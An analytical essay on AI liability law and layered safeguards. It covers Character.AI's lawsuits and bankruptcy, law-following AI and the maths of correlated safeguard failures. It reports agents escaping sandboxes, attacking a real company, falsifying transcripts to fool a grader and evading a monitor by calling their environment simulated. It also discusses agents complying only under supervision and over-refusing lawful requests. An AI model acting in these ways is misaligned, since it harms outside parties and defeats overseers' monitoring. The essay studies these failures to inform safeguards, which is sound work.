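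Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a high-risk system without logs will also break a legal requirement. A claimant could argue that this alone triggers the presumption of a defect. The argument might fail if the court decides that the logging rule wasn't meant to prevent the particular damage.

The deadline for bringing a claim can fall long after the minimum period for keeping logs ends. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with a general limit of ten years after the product reached the market. The AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, and a developer that deletes its logs then could lose its best defence long before it is sued.

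### Chatbots as products in American courts

A case against Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots playing characters, tested American courts' usual view that software is a service. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. She accused Character.AI of sexually and emotionally abusing her son (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

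In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product.

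A language model's design is hard to separate from its expression. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But if a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the family can blame the training that made this response likely, while the company can describe the response as speech. Trained-in refusals raise the same problem, because they are part of the product's design but their failures appear as words.

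Conway ruled at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death, and other courts don't have to follow her reasoning.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those questions. *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement* reports mediated settlements with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but other developers don't learn what a court would have required of the company or how much the harm cost it.

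Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November. Conway's decision may influence the judges in such cases but doesn't bind California's courts.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 it made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, and its founders returned to Google. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

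Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems appear to have been severe enough to cause the bankruptcy by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from his court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. It said its losses had improved to between $8 million and $9 million a month by August 2026.

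Lawsuits therefore probably hastened the bankruptcy but didn't cause it alone. By then the company was largely unable to pay court judgments. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims have to share what remains with its other creditors, often after secured lenders have been paid. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early filings it reviewed of how the lawsuits would be handled in the bankruptcy.

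Character.AI plans to pay creditors by selling its assets. Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that the company stop using its characters, offered $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, opened the bidding for the app and its user data at $10 million. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI tried to keep that bidder's backer secret. The judge required disclosure, and Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors.

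Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. That and Disney's $20 million total $44.7 million, which is less than the reported debts even before bankruptcy costs.

The buyer may not inherit the company's old liabilities. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. Buyers will usually pay more on these terms, which helps creditors. But someone harmed before the sale may have to seek payment from the old company, while the new owner earns money from the same chatbots.

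The sale could also remove some safeguards. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, after the first lawsuits. Liability should encourage this kind of change, although regulators were also pressing the company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that such restrictions are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for.

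The dispute over Character.AI's bankruptcy sale grew because the app held intimate conversations from about 21 million accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data in November. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale of data and models until it knows whether the company had a right to the data used to build the models.

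The company has since promised not to transfer under-18s' accounts or the associated data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it also says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. It could make some protections binding by writing them into its order.

### Reporting incidents to the states

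California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It includes injuries or deaths resulting from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

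A serious break-in can fall outside the California definition. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known physical injury, so a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception category. The agents falsified parts of transcripts to fool a grader, but a developer could argue that this didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Its requirements are scheduled to begin on 1 January 2027. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These laws require companies to report to the government, but they don't give an injured outsider a copy of the log or a right to compensation. Separate data breach laws may require a company to notify people whose data it has lost.

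### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Three US proposals differ in how they would prevent harm. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

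That last provision could be especially important for agents that pursue a task by forbidden means. If an agent attacked an outside company's servers, the company might have a claim without having to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Much would depend on the final wording, including whose intentions count. When a user directs an agent to attack someone, for example, the user intends the attack but the developer may not.

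The draft sensibly combines liability with inspections, since evaluators inside a company may learn of failures that victims never discover. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

### Failures without a claimant

The new European directive covers some failures of each type much better than others, because a claim depends on the damage as well as the cause.

| Type of failure | Example | Position under the directive |
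|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the user | A criminal uses an assistant to destroy a stranger's personal files | A claim is possible if the product was defective, for instance because it lacked safeguards against foreseeable misuse |
| Planted instructions | A hidden command makes an assistant delete family photographs | A claim is possible, and the attacker's role doesn't reduce the developer's liability |
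| Honest error | An assistant pays the wrong customer named Martin | No claim for a purely financial loss |
| Forbidden means | An agent breaks into a company's database | No claim for the company, though other laws may help |
| Diffuse harm | A shop's assistant delays refunds for customers who write clumsy English | No recognised damage |

Collective lawsuits can help when many people each suffer a small loss that the law recognises. Jones Day expects more of them in Europe, partly because the directive removes a €500 threshold for property damage. But combining thousands of claims doesn't help if none is valid on its own, as with the late refunds.

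Those customers may have rights under consumer or discrimination law if they ever learn of the pattern. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably wouldn't reveal it, because they don't normally cover a shop's refund assistant.

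## The dispute over designing agents to obey the law

The prospect of liability does little to restrain an AI agent's developer or user when nobody has a valid claim against them. Some legal scholars would therefore design the agent itself to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that agents in high-stakes roles refuse to break the law even when the people they work for want them to.

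If a shop owner told a law-following email assistant to delete invoices that a tax inspector had asked to see, the assistant would refuse, then carry on with the owner's other work. The proposal mainly concerns central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law of compensation for wrongs, and doesn't require perfect obedience to every law.

Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want agents to have a general disposition to obey the law, because language models can now read statutes and court decisions directly. Their proposal is therefore a form of trained-in refusal, with the same uncertainty about whether the training has worked.

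### Why obedience to the user is not enough

Much alignment research aims to make an agent carry out the intentions of its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal in this way but has no independent regard for the law. A henchman may still obey most laws, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police stop. But it would delete the invoices if it expected the owner to get away with it.

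A human bookkeeper has other reasons to refuse an unlawful instruction. She could go to prison or lose her reputation, and she may think it wrong. Under American agency law, she has no duty to carry it out and remains personally liable if she does. An AI agent that only follows its principal's intentions has none of these restraints.

The owner's liability may not be enough to keep an agent within the law. O'Keefe argued this in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 4*, published under his first name (Cullen, 2022). He points out that an agent can protect its principal from liability by hiding an offence as well as by not committing it. To estimate the principal's liability, the agent must already work out whether an act is illegal, so he thinks it simpler to have the agent refuse illegal acts directly.

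The argument is strongest when governments use the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner would have no person to sue, because the medical staff were deceived too. If the state also had strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner would get nothing.

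The same problem could arise on a national scale. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that would follow illegal orders would weaken that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents in sensitive government roles to be tested for whether they follow the law, and to pass, before deployment. They are less sure what to require of private companies, where a strict approval system could hold back innovation and limit personal freedom.

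More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that participants disagreed over whether liability would restrain private firms. Sceptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance doesn't seem to have made firms much more secure. But few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human employees.

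### Duties without rights

A basic legal difficulty with the proposal is that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Air Canada once tried to treat its chatbot as a legal entity in its own right, which should answer for what it did. A tribunal rejected the argument.

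One answer is to call an agent's act illegal if the same act by a human would be. Weil's liability proposal uses this test. California's and New York's frontier AI laws also use it when they describe certain risks (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026). O'Keefe expects the comparison to become strained as agents do things that no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once. The test also can't be applied to a law written only for AI, because no human could break such a law.

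He prefers to make agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but no rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues add that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognise a murder in progress and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Under existing law, some entities can face legal claims without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes two, Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which hold their own assets and need a regulator's approval before they operate. A similar arrangement could set aside money to pay an AI agent's fines and damages.

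Some workshop participants worried that treating the agent as an actor would draw attention away from its developer. Air Canada's argument suggests that companies would be tempted to shift attention this way. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users should have their own duty to ensure that an agent is law-following. Other participants objected that a court couldn't fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty unless the agent had some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal. The workshop report accepts this point, so agents would probably need a few rights after all.

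Many offences also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and scholars disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. This disagreement may matter less for design than for punishment. If an agent never makes false statements to obtain someone's property, it complies with a law against doing so, regardless of whether it can intend or know anything.

### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

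Legal rules often use words such as "reasonable", and even experts disagree about how to apply them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could interpret such rules by predicting how a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the agent's own chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. This method works poorly for rules that bind governments but rarely come before a court.

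The agent then has to decide how much legal risk to take. Suppose *p* is the chance that an act is unlawful, *h* is the harm of going ahead if it is, and *c* is the cost of refusing if it isn't. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If an unlawful act would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the agent should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that the act is unlawful, is above 10%. If the two would be equally harmful, it should refuse only when *p* is above 50%. In war, either mistake can be very harmful. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that an autonomous weapon with loose targeting rules could kill civilians, while one that wrongly refuses a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who rely on it.

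Hernandez Delgado asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for harmful acts that the wording allows, like the assistant that splits a payment to stay under its cap. To follow the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the contested moral reasoning that law was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can settle disputes about law, while ethics has no comparable authority. That helps once a dispute reaches court, but the agent has to act before then, so law can narrow the moral judgements it has to make but can't remove them.

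Laws also conflict. An American firm's assistant might run on servers in Ireland and email a customer in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law could apply, including where the servers, the developer, the user and the people affected are located. Lawyers already use established principles to decide which law applies, and an agent could consult an up-to-date legal database. It remains unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say.

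The harder case is a clear law that is unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by developers because the public has more say over it. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini depicting German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. But this argument depends on democratic lawmaking. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent might report dissidents because a statute requires it.

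Neither group of scholars wants law to be the only constraint, and Kolt and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. This approach works when the law permits something harmful, because the agent can still decline for other reasons. But when the law requires something harmful, the agent can avoid the harm only by breaking the law, so the designer has to decide in advance which principles take priority.

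### Perfect enforcement and control of the rules

The idea of regulating behaviour through technology is older than today's AI. In *Code: Version 2.0* (2006), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified four constraints on behaviour: laws, markets, social norms and architecture. Under a speeding law, drivers risk a later fine, while a speed bump slows them down directly. Software can also constrain behaviour directly, and O'Keefe and colleagues extend this idea from the design of the internet to the design of agents. Lessig worried that regulation by code could become too restrictive, for example in copyright.

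One concern is that officials adopt some rules without expecting full enforcement. If agents always obeyed such a rule, its practical effect could change without a vote. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the example of European data protection law, where automated monitoring could put rarely enforced rules into effect in ways legislators never intended.

People also change laws by breaking them and defending themselves in court. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and don't want agents to obey every law perfectly. But someone then has to decide which laws an agent may break, and a legislature could find that awkward to do in public.

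Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, has raised a moral objection to regulation by technology. If a system makes wrongdoing impossible, he argues, people no longer get to choose to do the right thing. The objection has limited force while people can still act without the agent. For example, the shop owner could still delete the invoices by hand. The objection would be stronger if ordinary business became impractical without AI.

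Whoever controls an agent's design also controls the rules it follows. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain warned that when devices stay connected to their makers, a company, or a government putting pressure on it, can change what they do after people have bought them. Many AI agents run on a company's servers, which makes such changes even easier. Zittrain is one of Kolt's co-authors, so he evidently doesn't see this danger as a reason to abandon legal alignment.

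Courts could also gain too much power. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every law-following agent, a single mistake could spread across the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the United States.

The proposal leaves a similar question about the president open. Presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so a president who wanted to act unlawfully could order the branch's AI agents to adopt a convenient interpretation. Agents that refused might be intruding on the president's authority. This is a serious gap because the strongest reason for the proposal is to restrain a lawless government.

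### Someone to answer for the act

He and colleagues start from the fact that no preventive system catches everything. They argue that when prevention fails, the victim has a legal remedy only if the harmful act can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. They helped build China's identity system for agents, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they present tracing as a complement to prevention.

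The argument is sound but incomplete, because a victim may still have no remedy even when the act is traceable. In the prison example, everyone would know which state ran the AI warden, but immunity would still defeat the prisoner's claim.

Some agents may also have no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that raises money, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. The paper draws on maritime law, where a ship can itself be the defendant, to suggest giving such agents a form of legal personhood. A victim could then sue the agent, but could recover only as much as the agent owned.

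Tracing also reduces privacy. A service could verify an agent's identity once per session, at each request or in every message. More frequent checks make more acts traceable, but also make it easier for the service to link everything the agent does. He and colleagues chose to check identity at each request, and only for services that require accountability.

Finding the responsible person is only the start of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on research about governments and other organisations to describe three phases. Those responsible explain what happened, the people entitled to an explanation question it, and a judgement follows. The result can be punishment, compensation, a corrected mistake or a change that prevents a repeat.

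A developer's control panel might let staff set permissions, stop an agent and replay its actions, but Shi and DiFranzo argue that these controls don't provide accountability unless users, auditors and affected outsiders can connect them to evidence and a remedy. They would trace a single act from the permission behind it to the affected person's chance to challenge it, and look for missing steps.

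The shop's late refunds would fail this test even if the control panel showed that every refund followed company policy. Designing the assistant to obey the law might not help the customers either, because the delays could be legal.

### Disputed facts and disputed values

Whether developers can make agents follow the law reliably is an empirical question. Lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned nothing higher than a B in 2022. But an agent may fail to apply a rule it knows, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company.

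Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests but not when supervision weakens. Such an agent could pass the government tests that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that current training can't guarantee that an agent will follow the law, so their proposal is more a goal for developers than a safeguard a prison service could rely on today.

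Researchers could also measure how often law-following agents refuse lawful requests, and whom those refusals affect. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues raises the possibility that an agent learns that men commit more violent crime, then refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Two officials might agree that a proposed search has a 20% chance of being unlawful, but disagree about whether an agent should carry it out. One may give more weight to the harm from an illegal search, and the other to the harm from delaying an investigation. Evidence also can't settle whether people should obey an unjust law, or how much privacy they should give up to make agents traceable.

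The dispute over government agents involves both kinds of disagreement. Lawyers can establish when immunity would leave a victim without a remedy, and Congress could change the immunity rules. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest creating a right to sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. They also consider banning governments from using agents at all, but doubt this is wise, partly because agents could improve public services and rival countries might adopt them anyway. How much efficiency to give up for protection against abuse is a political choice.

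## What happens when the safeguards are combined

Operators can use training, gates, review and the threat of liability together. How much an extra safeguard adds depends mainly on whether it fails in the same cases as the others.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of violations. If their failures are *independent*, a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The second safeguard stops nine in ten of the violations that get past the first, so only 1% get past both. The share that gets past both rises to 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5.

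The general formula for the share that both safeguards miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation. The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. In the example, the formula gives

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each safeguard scores 1 for every violation it misses and 0 for every one it catches, its average score is its miss rate *m*, and the standard deviation of its scores is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The product of the two safeguards' scores for a violation is 1 when both miss it and 0 otherwise, so the average product is the share of violations that gets past both. The correlation is that share minus *m*₁*m*₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations.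 Rearranging gives the formula.

A low correlation between two safeguards' misses can be misleading when their miss rates differ. If one safeguard misses 10% of violations and the other 1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. It is safer to run both safeguards on the same violations and count how many get past both.

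The correlation between two safeguards also isn't enough to predict how much a third would add. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 violations are photographs of handwritten forms, which none of the operator's filters can read. Each filter also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other filters, so its total miss rate is 10%. Two filters together miss about 53 violations and three miss about 50, whereas three fully independent filters with the same miss rate would miss about one. The operator would gain far more if the third filter could read handwriting.

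Extra filters also block more legitimate work. If either of two filters can block an email, and each wrongly stops 1% of harmless mail, together they stop about 2% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they stop about 1.5%, because they often wrongly block the same emails. The operator could instead block an email only when both filters flag it. That would nearly eliminate false blocks, but 19% of violations would get through if misses were independent. Claude Code's two-stage reviewer works this way, which is why its second stage reduced false blocks but raised the miss rate.

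Multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer when one of the safeguards is review after the fact. If a gate and a later review each miss 10% independently, only 1% of violations stay undiscovered, but 10% still take effect. For a leaked medical history, the review comes too late to reduce the harm. For a slow leak that reviewers usually stop after a fifth of the damage, the remaining harm is

10% × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 2.8%

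of what it would be with no safeguards.

### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Shared training data is one cause of correlated failure. Two filters trained on the same typed English emails will probably both perform poorly on Tagalog, even if different companies built them. Two safeguards can also share a weakness because they run on the same model, or on models from the same family.

Some figures on planted instructions suggest that correlated failure happens in practice. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex missed under 1% of the main kinds of attack in OpenAI's own tests. In Trajectory Labs' tests, however, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded about 31% as often with the reviewer as without it. The two tests used different attacks, so comparing them can't isolate the cause, but correlated failure would produce this much higher miss rate on attacks that have already fooled the model.

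A monitor can also fail because it relies on the model's own account. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reviews records after the fact, on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning text described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

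That result seems to favour hiding the reasoning from monitors, but the offline monitor flagged the internal research model's break-in largely because the model's reasoning described the harm. Without that text, the monitor would probably have missed the incident, since the tool calls and results didn't make the harm obvious. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

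Infrastructure can also create a shared weakness. Before the Hugging Face breach, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal package service through which the agents later got out. Raftari concludes from such cases that controls that each look acceptable on their own can still combine to leave a way out.

OpenAI now says its controls for prevention, detection and mitigation should overlap but be independent of one another. It is adding one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the wider group of machines. It is also preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries, so an agent that takes over a machine can't simply open a new route from there.

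Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. Uchibeke contrasts a sandbox, which can contain malicious code but has no information about a company's spending limits, with a payment gate, which enforces those limits but can't stop an attack on the operating system. Getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the other. Combining them helps less if the gate runs on a machine that the agent can take over.

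Attackers can undo some of the benefit of combining safeguards by searching for cases that both miss. An operator who measures the correlation between the safeguards' failures on ordinary mistakes may therefore greatly underestimate it for deliberate attacks.

### The companies' replays

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI checked whether safeguards missing from the tests would have helped. They mostly used *replays*, which run a safeguard over the record of an incident to see what it would have flagged or blocked. But OpenAI ran a new evaluation to test its harness and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

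| Safeguard | Company's finding | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: live monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught the behaviour reliably | Built after the incidents |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three main incidents | Built for customers' use |
| Anthropic: auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three, denying 66% of actions by Mythos 5, 55% by Opus 4.7 and 7% by the internal research model | Built for customers' use |
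| Anthropic: offline monitors | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but flagged the other two | New when tested |
| OpenAI: production harness and system prompt | Cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline | Built for customers' use |
| OpenAI: action reviewer | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Built for customers' use |
| OpenAI: current chain-of-thought monitoring | Would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach | Expanded after the incident |

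The most encouraging results come from safeguards already in the companies' products. Nobody designed Fable 5's classifiers or auto mode around these incidents, yet they would probably have prevented most of the harm. This suggests that ordinary customers' agents are better protected than the agents in the tests were.

The classifiers' perfect score has limited value as evidence. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the exercise before it went wrong. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without those instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers detect hacking and don't distinguish a permitted target from a real company. Anthropic leaves them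 out of cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

Auto mode has the opposite problem. Its instructions are not to block the intended activity in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the internal research model's attack looked unusually like one. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, the model would have had about a 48% chance of taking ten actions before the first block, which can be enough to do a lot of damage.

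A replay can't show what an agent would do after a block, so Anthropic restarted the models from that point in a limited number of runs. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions in slightly different forms, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic expects auto mode to stop Mythos 5 in most cases but didn't run enough tests to measure how often the model would get through.

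OpenAI describes its tests of the harness and action reviewer as preliminary. A fall to less than 1% of the baseline is large, but the remaining risk depends on how high the baseline was. If agents originally compromised infrastructure in half their runs, they might still do so in up to one run in 200. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the test doesn't show which helped more.

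The finding about chain-of-thought monitoring depends on people as well as software. An alert on 27 June had already led responders to the cybersecurity evaluation, and they let it continue. Paging the security team earlier would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on the alert. OpenAI's new rule on pausing activity makes such action more likely, but replaying old transcripts can't test whether staff would follow the rule.

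The companies ran all these tests on their own systems, using a few past incidents. The safeguards built after those incidents had an extra advantage because their designers knew what had gone wrong. A fairer test would use incidents the designers hadn't seen. Anthropic left its January incident out of the replays of its classifiers and auto mode, and it plans a separate assessment of Mythos 5's actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Transcripts from both could provide a further check, although they also involve cybersecurity exercises.

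Outsiders have little to compare these results with. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra worked on, gave outsiders a separate look at the agents' behaviour but didn't rerun every safeguard in the table. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's technical report for saying too little about the company's decisions and safety culture. This criticism matters here because a better monitor would not correct a habit of letting evaluations continue.

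### Adding and removing one layer

A controlled comparison keeps the attacks the same and changes one safeguard at a time. In a small example, researchers tested Anthropic's offline monitor by changing only whether it could read the model's reasoning. The flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50% when the reasoning was hidden, so the reasoning text caused the monitor's failure in that transcript. But this was a single incident, and the effect differed for the internal research model.

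Uchibeke ran a larger test in which people competed for a $5,000 bounty by trying to talk an agent into forbidden actions. The test covered 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time when the policy at the gate was permissive, which left the model's own judgement as the main protection. With a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

Zero successes in 879 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 0.34%, with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but one person may have tried the same trick many times. The two policies also faced different groups of attackers. Uchibeke, whose company developed the gate, describes the groups as comparable. Differences between them are unlikely to explain a drop from 74.6% to zero, so the gate's restrictions probably account for most of it, but the result covers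 only actions that the gate's rules forbid.

Uchibeke also cites a test in which PCAS, another system that enforces rules outside the model, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% across several leading models. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use web browsers, blocked all 12 planted-instruction attacks in a test and added 7% to 15% to response times. Twelve attacks are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a safeguard that missed 10% of attacks would still have about a 28% chance of stopping all 12.

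These comparisons show that a gate can make up for a model that is easily persuaded. They don't measure how often two imperfect safeguards miss the same violations. Researchers could measure this by testing the same violations with no safeguards, with each one alone and with both. If each safeguard alone let 10% through, a combined rate near 1% would indicate that they fail independently, while a rate near 10% would mean that the second added almost nothing.

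The test also needs enough violations. With 100 violations, independent safeguards would miss one on average, and safeguards with a correlation of 0.5 would miss five or six. Chance could easily hide that difference. With 1,000, the expected numbers would be 10 and 55, which are much easier to tell apart.

The researchers would also need to count completed tasks, since gates such as FORGE can stop attacks at the expense of ordinary work.

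### How review improves prevention

Gates and reviewers can inform each other. Uchibeke's gate creates a signed record of every decision, including the reason for any refusal. Reviewers can use those records to find agents that keep testing a limit. If reviewers find that the limit is wrong, the operator can change it.

Review can also expose flaws in training that are too rare to notice in individual runs. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and that reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was therefore acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, and some of those tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. A developer that finds such a pattern can repair or remove the tasks.

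Anthropic has also turned the incidents into tests that it now runs before releasing a model. In one scenario, an agent gets ordinary software or data engineering work that it can't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that much of the improvement came from removing training tasks that rewarded cheating, but it hasn't confirmed this.

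OpenAI is making similar changes. It is adding graders that penalise misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and setting severity thresholds for when staff should contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or correct it before the next training run. In response to the message boards, it is also training agents to resist messages from other agents over unverified channels.

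However, this exchange of information can make safeguards more alike. If a developer trains a model on everything a monitor flags, the model will improve on those cases, and its remaining failures will increasingly be ones the monitor misses. Suppose the model and the monitor each start with a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, so 2.8% of violations get past both. If training halves both miss rates but raises the correlation to 0.8, about 4.1% get past both, even though separate tests would show each safeguard missing half as many violations as before.

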